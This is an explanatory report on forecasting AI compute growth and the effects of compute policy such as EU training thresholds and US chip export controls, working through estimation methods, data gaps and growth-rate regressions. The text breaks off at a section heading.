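# Forecasting AI compute trends and the effects of compute policy from scarce data

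## The quantities, policies and kinds of uncertainty involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need large amounts of computing power, known as compute, to train and run. Compute is one of the main technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Companies and governments therefore try to forecast how much compute AI will use. Governments have also begun to write rules about compute, which requires forecasting what a given rule would change. Both kinds of forecast rest on short data series, in which many values are outsiders' estimates, and on causal claims that experts dispute.

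The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate of such steps per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train one model, and it is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

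For example, a cluster of chips that sustains 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) performs 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Four quantities and the difference between a stock and a flow

Forecasters most often start with the training compute of the largest models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run Epoch could estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

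The number of chips sold per quarter is a broader measure because it includes chips that run models as well as chips that train them. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing speed as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI measures speed by each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. On that measure, Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, while the H20, a version Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. Peak speed is a rough guide to usefulness. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include an estimate that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

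Installed capacity means the chips running in data centers. It lags behind sales, and nobody outside the industry knows by how much. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that date. If it takes two quarters, the estimate falls by 25%, to about 12 million.

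Regulators also want to know how many models exceed a given threshold of training compute. This number depends on how training compute is distributed across all models, as well as on the largest amount used.

Chip sales are easy to confuse with installed capacity, but the two can grow at quite different rates. Installed capacity is a stock, meaning an accumulated quantity. Sales are a flow, meaning the rate at which something adds to a stock or reduces it. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales add up to 1.36 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 and 3.89 million a year later, a 2.9-fold rise. Over the same year, cumulative sales since 2022, which are a stock, rose 3.3-fold, from 5.0 million to 16.5 million. The stock grew faster than the flow because four quarters of sales added 11.6 million to a base of only 5.0 million.

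Suppose that sales had stayed at 3.89 million a quarter from that point. The flow would not have grown, but the stock would have almost doubled within a year, to 32 million. (This figure ignores chips that wear out or that owners retire, which Epoch considers negligible while the stock grows so quickly.) The total amount of compute can therefore increase a great deal even when chip sales have stopped growing.

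Even careful sources can confuse additions to computing capacity with the total. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1) to quarterly sales but described it as the growth of total computing capacity. A more recent Epoch AI estimate is for quarterly additions, which have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

### Policies whose effects people forecast

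Compute governance is policy that acts on AI through computing hardware or its use. The case for it depends on chips being physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free. Officials can also count chips, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them.

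A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. The best-known one is in *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act. In the European Commission's text of July 2026, the article presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) names some of the dangers, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. The threshold determines which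 developers have extra duties but doesn't limit how large a model they can train. Its reach changes as training compute grows. Grok 4 took about fifty times the threshold amount, and if frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, its ratio to a fixed threshold does too. The Act therefore directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Chip export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to certain countries. The main example is the US rules on sales to China. These rules directly target a flow, the chips that reach Chinese buyers. By reducing that flow, the US government hopes to limit a stock, China's installed computing capacity, and therefore the capability of Chinese AI systems. A forecaster has to establish each link separately, because any of them can fail. Buyers may smuggle chips or rent computing time abroad, domestic manufacturers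 may expand, and developers may learn to get more capability from less computing power. Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and decoupling among the risks of compute governance in general.

Caps go further than thresholds and remain proposals. A cap on training runs would forbid any run above a set size. A cap on hardware would make such runs impractical, for instance by physically limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, a mechanism Sastry and colleagues discuss. Some proponents want to prevent particular dangerous models, while others want to slow AI progress as a whole to gain time for safety work or regulation. The effects of a cap are harder to forecast than those of export controls because no one has observed a cap in operation. They also depend on algorithmic progress, since better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed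 cap restricts capabilities less over time.

### Why the data are scarce

Only a few developers can afford a frontier training run, and each completes few of them in a year. A chart of the largest runs since 2020 therefore has few relevant points, even if it also includes many smaller models. There is even less data on why compute has grown. When Epoch AI broke the growth of training compute into its causes, only 22 models had an estimate of how much of their chips' peak speed the developer had achieved, and Epoch left that factor out. Epoch's comparison of company spending on research compute and on final training runs had only three data points, and Epoch called the evidence inconclusive.

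Companies also keep their figures private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment of AI developers, found that training compute is among the subjects on which they disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the test, which added indicators and assessed companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. But Epoch also has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, which is consistent with a real decline in disclosure. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at 5-fold growth a year someone has presumably trained a larger model since. Analysts fill such gaps with estimates based on hardware, spending and running time, which add data points but don't make the record much more reliable.

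The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. A medical trial approximates the counterfactual with a control group, but export controls have no control group, because no one can observe a China that bought chips freely after 2022. The first controls also took effect just as ChatGPT set off an investment boom, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Comparisons with other countries or other chips help a little, but the boom affected those too.

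Governments have repeatedly changed the rules on chip exports. According to Epoch AI's notes on Nvidia's products, the A800 and H800, which complied with the first US controls, were on sale from late 2022 until a ban in October 2023. The weaker H20 followed in February 2024 and sold steadily until April 2025. Epoch estimates that H20 sales fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third. Anyone measuring the effect of export controls therefore has about a year of data under one rule and about eighteen months under the next, and buyers probably stockpiled before each change. Controls also give people a reason to falsify records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling.

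Forecasters consequently have few chances to find out how good they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review, lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of AI forecasting. Compute forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of general intelligence because somebody can eventually count chips, but a forecast for 2030 still can't be checked until then.

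### Kinds of uncertainty

If the compute used in the largest language-model training run keeps growing 5-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 will use 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as much compute as that of 2027. This forecast could be wrong in several distinct ways.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the values of the numbers in a model whose form is taken as given. Here the form is steady exponential growth, and the unknown number is the yearly growth rate. Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x per year implies total growth of 64x to 216x over three years. More data of the same kind would narrow this range.

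Structural uncertainty means not knowing which causes and equations belong in the model. Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, yearly growth drops from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold, and three-year growth drops from 125-fold to 46-fold. Developers might instead add chips faster and stay on the old trend. Another possibility is that the leading laboratories come to use most of the world's chips, after which they cannot grow faster than the total supply. At the 3-fold yearly growth that Epoch estimates for the world's stock in 2025, three-year growth would be 27-fold. Both results are below the entire forecast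 range of 64-fold to 216-fold. Estimating the old growth rate more precisely would not have revealed either possibility, and would have made the forecaster more confident in the wrong range.

Uncertainty due to chance would remain even if someone knew the right model and all its parameter values. The largest training run of a year is a single event, and a data center fire or a failed attempt can delay it into the next year. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest run doubles about every five months, so a delay of that length can halve the figure for 2030.

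A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. It has to allow for both chance and uncertain parameters. The range of 64 to 216 allows only for uncertainty about the growth rate, so it is not a prediction interval. Suppose, for illustration, that chance shifts the result by a factor of 2 in either direction, as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. Combining this with the uncertainty about the growth rate gives a 90% interval of roughly 35 to 450. The 90% probability holds only if growth is exponential, and the interval still excludes the supply-limited answer of 27.

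A scenario is a coherent set of assumptions and their consequences, with or without a probability. For example, if training runs stop getting longer in 2027 and developers add chips no faster than before, the result is 46. That figure is not the lower end of an interval, because nobody has said how likely the assumptions are. Epoch AI labelled two of its projections of model counts "conservative" and "aggressive" and defined them by setting three inputs, such as investment in the largest run, to extreme values. Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. Sarma and colleagues observe that defense planners prepare for contingencies whose likelihood they still dispute, and they recommend treating AI forecasts the same way.

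A forecaster who cannot choose between structures can keep several. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity from different models, parameter values or forecasters. The forecasts 125, 46 and 27 form a small ensemble. Ensemble spread is how far the members differ, usually measured by their standard deviation. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, the standard deviation of these three forecasts corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. Forecasters need outcomes to test whether a wide spread goes with a large error. They can get some without waiting by using a hindcast, a forecast of past years made as if their outcomes were unknown. For example, a model given data only up to the end of 2022 would have to predict the 2023 surge in chip sales.

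The first steps are to assemble a record from partial disclosures, fit a growth rate to it, project compute from spending, chip supply and power, and model feedback and delay. The policy questions come next: how many models a threshold will cover, what export controls change, and how much a reduction in compute would slow AI progress. Scenarios follow, for cases where no one can defend a probability. The last step is to build ensembles and test whether their spread predicts their error.

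## Assembling a record from partial disclosures

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, analysts can estimate it by counting the arithmetic operations that the training required (the token method) or those that the chips performed (the hardware method).

### Two estimates for one model

The token method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

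Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it processes. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter for each token. If a model sends each token through only part of the network, the analyst counts only the parameters in that part.

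The hardware method is the formula from the previous section, in which the share of peak speed achieved is known as utilization.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, is one of the few large models for which outsiders can use both methods. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The token method gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

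Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days, or 6.8 × 10^6 seconds. An H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the hardware method gives:

16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (6.8 × 10^6) = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is 16% higher than the token estimate. Meta measured utilization while training was running normally, but the chip-hours probably also include faults, restarts and perhaps later stages of training. If the token estimate is right, average utilization over all the chip-hours was about 35%. The token method also slightly underestimates compute because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones.

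Most developers don't report utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for ordinary training on H800 chips, a range wide enough to allow a twofold error. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores, uses chips less fully. For that stage they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Switching between the middles of these two ranges changes the FLOP estimate about threefold. The token method doesn't solve the problem, because producing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and token, not 6, and developers rarely disclose how many attempts the model made.

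### From company accounts to a count of chips

Epoch AI's chip sales dataset covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. None of them regularly publishes how many AI chips it sells. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that Epoch's method for each company depends on the available evidence.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price to estimate the number sold. For the H100 and the similar H200, the estimated price in 2024 was $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the median and a 90% interval.

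Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, Epoch's total is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents. The Hopper figures are a weaker check because Epoch adjusted its model after fixing a programming error in January 2026. The fix pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, and Epoch raised its price assumptions to bring the count back down. Huang's slide also listed 6 million Blackwells, which is double the number of chips because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.

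Google buys its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the design firm Broadcom, so Epoch starts from Broadcom's accounts. In its 2024 fiscal year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, 65% to 70% of it from custom chips. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. To convert this revenue into a number of chips, Epoch estimates the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch's range of margins includes both 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at the lower margin and almost $2,900 at the higher one, so the choice of margin can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

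The evidence on Amazon is thinner. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that two data centers built for the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It assumed this was about half of all Trainium2s and so estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. But Amazon disclosed that it had deployed only 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Some of the difference may be chips that Amazon had bought but not yet installed. The error is about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, which is only a few percent of the world total but serious for estimates of Amazon's share.

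For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' figures. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch mostly followed SemiAnalysis, partly because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Its 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents therefore reflects uncertainty in the figures it chose, but hardly any uncertainty about whether it chose the right ones.

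In early 2026 the dataset had 127 entries, each for one type of chip in one quarter, and 123 of them had intervals. The entry for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, for example, is 148,000 chips, with an interval of 113,000 to 191,000. Changing the assumptions can move an estimate further than such intervals suggest. In January 2026 Epoch concluded that Google switches to new TPU models faster than previously assumed, and lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. These revisions raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised their estimated combined computing power by 36%.

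### Power, spending and customs records

Analysts can also estimate the computing capacity of individual data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview describes a dataset that estimates each site's power use, computing capacity and construction dates from satellite images and permits. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Large sites are easier to find, so the other 56% may not grow at the same rate.

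To convert a site's power into compute, an analyst must know which chips the site contains. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, a Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's large server systems, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. So 100 megawatts can support about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 121,000 H100s. The analyst must also find out whether a stated power figure includes cooling and other building loads, which can add 10% to 70% to the power used by the computing equipment.

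Epoch uses these conversions in its chip users dataset, which covers five leading developers. OpenAI is the only one that has disclosed its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From the 2025 figure, Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method 506,000. The intervals overlap, but OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

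The record for Anthropic combines the two methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Epoch's estimate for a year earlier is 209,000, which implies 5.7-fold growth. But the earlier estimate is based on cloud spending, and the later one mainly on Anthropic's power capacity as described in an OpenAI memo to investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Some of the 5.7-fold growth may therefore come from the change of method. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

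Estimating national shares requires different evidence. Epoch AI's chip imports dataset combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, because customs records miss chips that a country makes for itself. Epoch's *AI chips* overview puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. Customs records show where hardware went but not who uses it, because companies can rent chips abroad. They also depend on honest declarations, so the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same server trade matters.

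Two methods can also agree by luck. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the work its AI systems do. A colleague's count based on chip supply, which the writer had not seen when making the estimate, came to 2.7 million. But the workload estimate divides a requirement of about 558,000 H100-equivalents by the share of China's chips in use at any moment, which the writer set at 20%. The writer's own range for that share, 10% to 30%, would give anything from 5.6 million to 1.9 million.

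### Research compute outside the final training run

Records of training compute usually cover only the final run that produces a released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, for generating training data and for models they never release. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs, which came to 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier Epoch estimate put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024.

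These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher because developers keep chips busier during a final run than during experiments. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true percentage may be lower. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Even so, final runs are a minority of spending at all three companies. A developer could therefore expand its research compute considerably without the increase appearing in a record of training runs.

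### Which way the gaps push a trend

Estimation errors distort a growth rate only if the percentage error changes over time. If Epoch overestimated every chip price by 10%, for example, its totals would be too low but would still grow at the right rate.

Epoch AI's list of notable models favors those that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or came into wide use. This selection hardly affects the trend in the largest training runs, which usually qualify. But it leaves out many small models, so the typical model looks larger than it is. If small models become less likely to qualify as the field grows, the estimated trend for typical models will also be too steep.

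Recent models enter the record late because citations accumulate slowly and analysts need time to make estimates. Adding a missing model can raise the compute of a year's largest known training run but never lower it, so the latest values tend to be too low and the trend too flat. Closed models with undisclosed compute bias the trend in the same way for longer, especially if the best-documented recent models are open ones with less training compute. Analysts sometimes fill such a gap by assuming the missing model followed the existing trend, which makes the trend look better supported without adding evidence.

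Nine of the 127 chip sales entries cover only part of a quarter, usually because a company's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar. Treating a partial quarter as complete exaggerates growth if it comes at the start of the series and understates growth if it comes at the end. The dataset covers Nvidia from 2022 but focuses on 2024 onward for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Adding these companies partway through inflates apparent growth, although Epoch AI believes the missing volumes were small. Epoch's estimates of how much compute the five largest cloud companies own start in 2024 because it had tracked Google's TPUs only since 2023.

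Using peak speed as a measure of useful work can bias a trend in either direction. If reinforcement learning takes up more of training and lowers utilization, useful training work grows more slowly than peak speed. In inference (running a trained model) for AI agents, useful work seems to grow faster than peak speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

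The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier, which Li set against 2.6-fold growth in peak 8-bit speed, comes from this index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the figure covers the year to the second quarter of 2026 and has a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Much of the difference between the two growth figures comes from Blackwell chips, which made up 73% of inference capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak speed. The index counts one Blackwell GB300 as eight H200s.

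The index is also theoretical and ignores differences in software. When Epoch tested it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half its predicted throughput. If all Blackwell chips fell short by half and other chips didn't, the 4.6-fold growth could shrink to as little as 2.9-fold. That is much closer to the 2.6-fold growth in peak speed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A forecaster should choose the unit that fits the question: FLOP for a training threshold, watts for electricity demand, and something like Epoch's index for how many agents the world can run. Recording chips by model lets the forecaster convert between units later, whereas a total in H100-equivalents can't be converted back into counts of each model.

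### A checklist for each estimate

The vintage of an estimate is the date it was made, not the date it describes. Forecasters should keep old vintages when they add new ones, because a hindcast from the end of 2024 is fair only if it uses the figures available then. Otherwise, revisions such as the 36% increase for TPUs can give the model information that nobody had at the time. The table uses Epoch's estimate for OpenAI as an example.

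| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity and the date it describes | Compute used by OpenAI on December 31, 2025 (a stock) |
| Unit | H100-equivalents, by peak 8-bit speed |
| Estimate and interval | 1.74 million; 90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| What the company disclosed | 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity |
| What the analyst assumed | Mix of Nvidia chips, power per chip, delay between sale and use |
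| What the estimate leaves out | Probably Microsoft's own use of OpenAI models, which could add up to 25% |
| Result of another method | 1.64 million, from cloud spending |
| Errors shared with other entries | Power per chip, which also affects the estimate for Anthropic |
| Likely direction of bias | Too high if the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling |
| Vintage and earlier values | September 2026; keep this value after any revision |

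## Fitting a growth rate to a short series

The simplest forecast assumes that a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor every year. To estimate that factor from a record such as Epoch AI's chip sales, forecasters usually use log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the values:

ln(sales) = a + b × time + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. The regression picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into a straight line. It also gives a 10% error the same weight in 2022 as in late 2025, when quarterly sales were about fifty times larger. With time in years, the yearly growth factor g equals e^b, and the doubling time follows from it:

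doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A growth factor of 3.3 corresponds to a doubling time of 7.0 months, and a factor of 2.5 to 9.1 months.

### How far the forecast can miss

If growth really is exponential and the errors are independent, the prediction interval on the logarithmic scale is:

forecast ± c × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

In this formula, n is the number of quarters in the fit and s is the typical size of an error. The multiplier c sets the probability, and is about 1.8 for a 90% interval with 14 quarters. The date of the forecast is x₀, and x̄ is the average date in the data. Under the root, the 1 represents chance variation in a single quarter, 1/n represents uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term represents uncertainty about the slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance between x₀ and x̄, because an error in the slope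 shifts the line more at dates farther from the average.

Epoch AI's January 2026 table covers 14 full quarters, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, plus a partial quarter at each end. A line fitted to log sales in the 14 full quarters has a residual standard deviation, s, of about 0.22, so sales typically differ from the trend by about 25%. The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 1.5 in either direction at the middle of the series, 1.6 for the next quarter and 2.0 four years after the last full quarter.

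Epoch calculated its published interval for yearly growth, 2.7 to 4.1, only from the standard error of the slope, so it is not a prediction interval.

### Neighboring quarters are not independent

If chip sales are above the trend in one quarter, they are usually above it in the next one too, because a popular chip sells for several quarters and a shortage takes time to clear. The way analysts build the series adds to this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, so one disclosed figure can affect two neighboring quarters. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, the dataset has the same estimate of 100,000 chips in every quarter of 2024, so those four entries are not four independent pieces of evidence.

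The lag-one correlation, written ρ, measures how closely each quarter's error follows the error of the quarter before. If the influence of an error fades by the same proportion each quarter, n quarters carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, 16 quarters carry about as much information as three independent ones (16 × 0.3 / 1.7 = 2.8). The formula strictly applies to an average, but it is a reasonable guide for a slope. The standard error should therefore be about 2.4 times as large as a simple regression gives, and Epoch's interval of 2.7 to 4.1 would widen to roughly 2.0 to 5.4.

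The 0.7 is an illustration, and in the 14-quarter fit the correlation is about 0.5, so the 14 quarters carry about as much information as five independent ones. But short series tend to understate the correlation, and fitting a straight line through a real change of trend creates some correlation. A forecaster can model the correlation or use a block bootstrap, which repeats the fit on randomly drawn runs of neighboring quarters. Neither method works well with so few quarters, so it is safer to report results for several values of ρ.

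### The seven-month and nine-month estimates

The seven-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The nine-month doubling time comes from its October estimate that sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over four years, sales would grow 119-fold at the January rate and 39-fold at the October rate. Even at the lower end of the January interval, they would grow 53-fold.

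These figures look like evidence that growth slowed sharply during 2026. However, Epoch had changed the fitting window as well as adding data. The two effects can be separated by keeping the January data and changing only the window:

| Data | Window | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Second quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2025 | 3.9-fold |
| January 2026 | First quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7-fold |
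| October 2026 | Since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |

The first two rows are new fits to the table Epoch AI published in January. On a logarithmic scale, the change of window accounts for about four fifths of the fall from 3.9 to 2.5, and new quarters and revisions to old ones account for the rest. Most of the slowdown was therefore already in the January data, where sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier. Epoch's separate estimate that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025 is also consistent with this.

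The rate in the first row is higher than Epoch's own 3.3, and the partial quarters may be part of the reason. The January table includes less than a month of Nvidia's sales for the last quarter of 2025, so total sales seem to fall by more than half. Including the partial quarters at both ends lowers the fitted rate from 3.9 to 3.4.

The choice of window matters more than the prediction interval around either line. For the third quarter of 2029, the line fitted to the longer window predicts sales of about 1.2 billion H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 2.4 billion. The line fitted to the shorter window predicts about 220 million, with an interval of 130 to 360 million. The intervals don't overlap, because each is calculated assuming that its line is correct.

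For a forecast made in late 2026, the 2.5-fold rate is the better starting point. Sales in 2022 were so small that a single product, the H100, could multiply them within a year. Nothing comparable can happen from today's base. But the interval around that rate should allow for another change in the trend.

Press reports of growth rates tend to omit such allowances. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues used a nine-month doubling time in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* to project that the number of AI chips in data centers would rise tenfold, to about 200 million, by the end of 2028. Over those 28 months, the number would rise 8.6-fold if it doubled every nine months and 16-fold if it doubled every seven.

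### Choosing a window and testing for a break

Fitting to a short window captures current conditions, but a temporary surge can look like a trend. A line fitted to the January 2026 estimates for the four quarters of 2023 would have predicted sales of 20 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, about five times the actual 3.9 million. Starting the fit in the second quarter of 2022 instead would have given 6.6 million, still too high but much closer.

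A long window can average over conditions that no longer exist. Using one can also mean measuring a different quantity, if only some of the data go back far enough. For example, Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.3-fold a year since 2019 is for the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. That is a stock, and it covers only one company, so the rate can't simply replace a growth rate for worldwide sales.

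The window for chip sales should ideally cover at least one full change of chip generation. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in new AI chips grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A line fitted to all 12 quarters gives 49% a year. That rate matches neither period, but it may be the best of the three for a forecast several years ahead, because the forecast will span both slow and fast periods.

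A forecaster who suspects that the trend changed on a known date can use a Chow test. This compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after the date. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line and S₂ the sum for the two separate lines together, the test statistic is:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so we use F to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. With a break at the start of 2024, the 14 quarters in the January table give an S₁ of 0.563 and an S₂ of 0.290, so F is 4.7. This is above the usual 5% threshold of 4.1, so the break seems to be significant.

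That threshold is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one has many chances to find an accidental break. Such a search requires a stricter threshold, which here is about 5.9 for large samples, and the 2024 break falls short of it.

Searching the January table gives a different break date. The largest F, about 12.8, is for a break before the second quarter of 2023, when sales doubled in a single quarter as H100 shipments rose sharply. With that jump in the model, a further break at the start of 2024 also improves the fit. But the middle line is then fitted to only three quarters, and three points are almost always close to some straight line. Correlation between quarters also inflates all these F values.

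The safest way to choose a break is to use outside evidence, such as the date of a product launch or a new export rule, and to write down the choice before fitting anything. A forecaster who has already fitted the data can report the growth rate for every plausible starting date. A hindcast is a further check if the forecaster chooses the window by the same rule at each past date, instead of picking the window that would have worked best.

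Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing since 2024 but cautioned that it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowing may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but recorded no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The lack of significance doesn't show that growth held steady, because a test on about ten correlated quarters would detect only a large slowdown.

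A single company can also change worldwide sales quickly. A week after the October estimate, Epoch AI reported that shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If worldwide quarterly sales were then near 10 million, as 2.5-fold growth from a year earlier implies, the additional TPUs were about a tenth of the total.

### The 2018 trend and its revision

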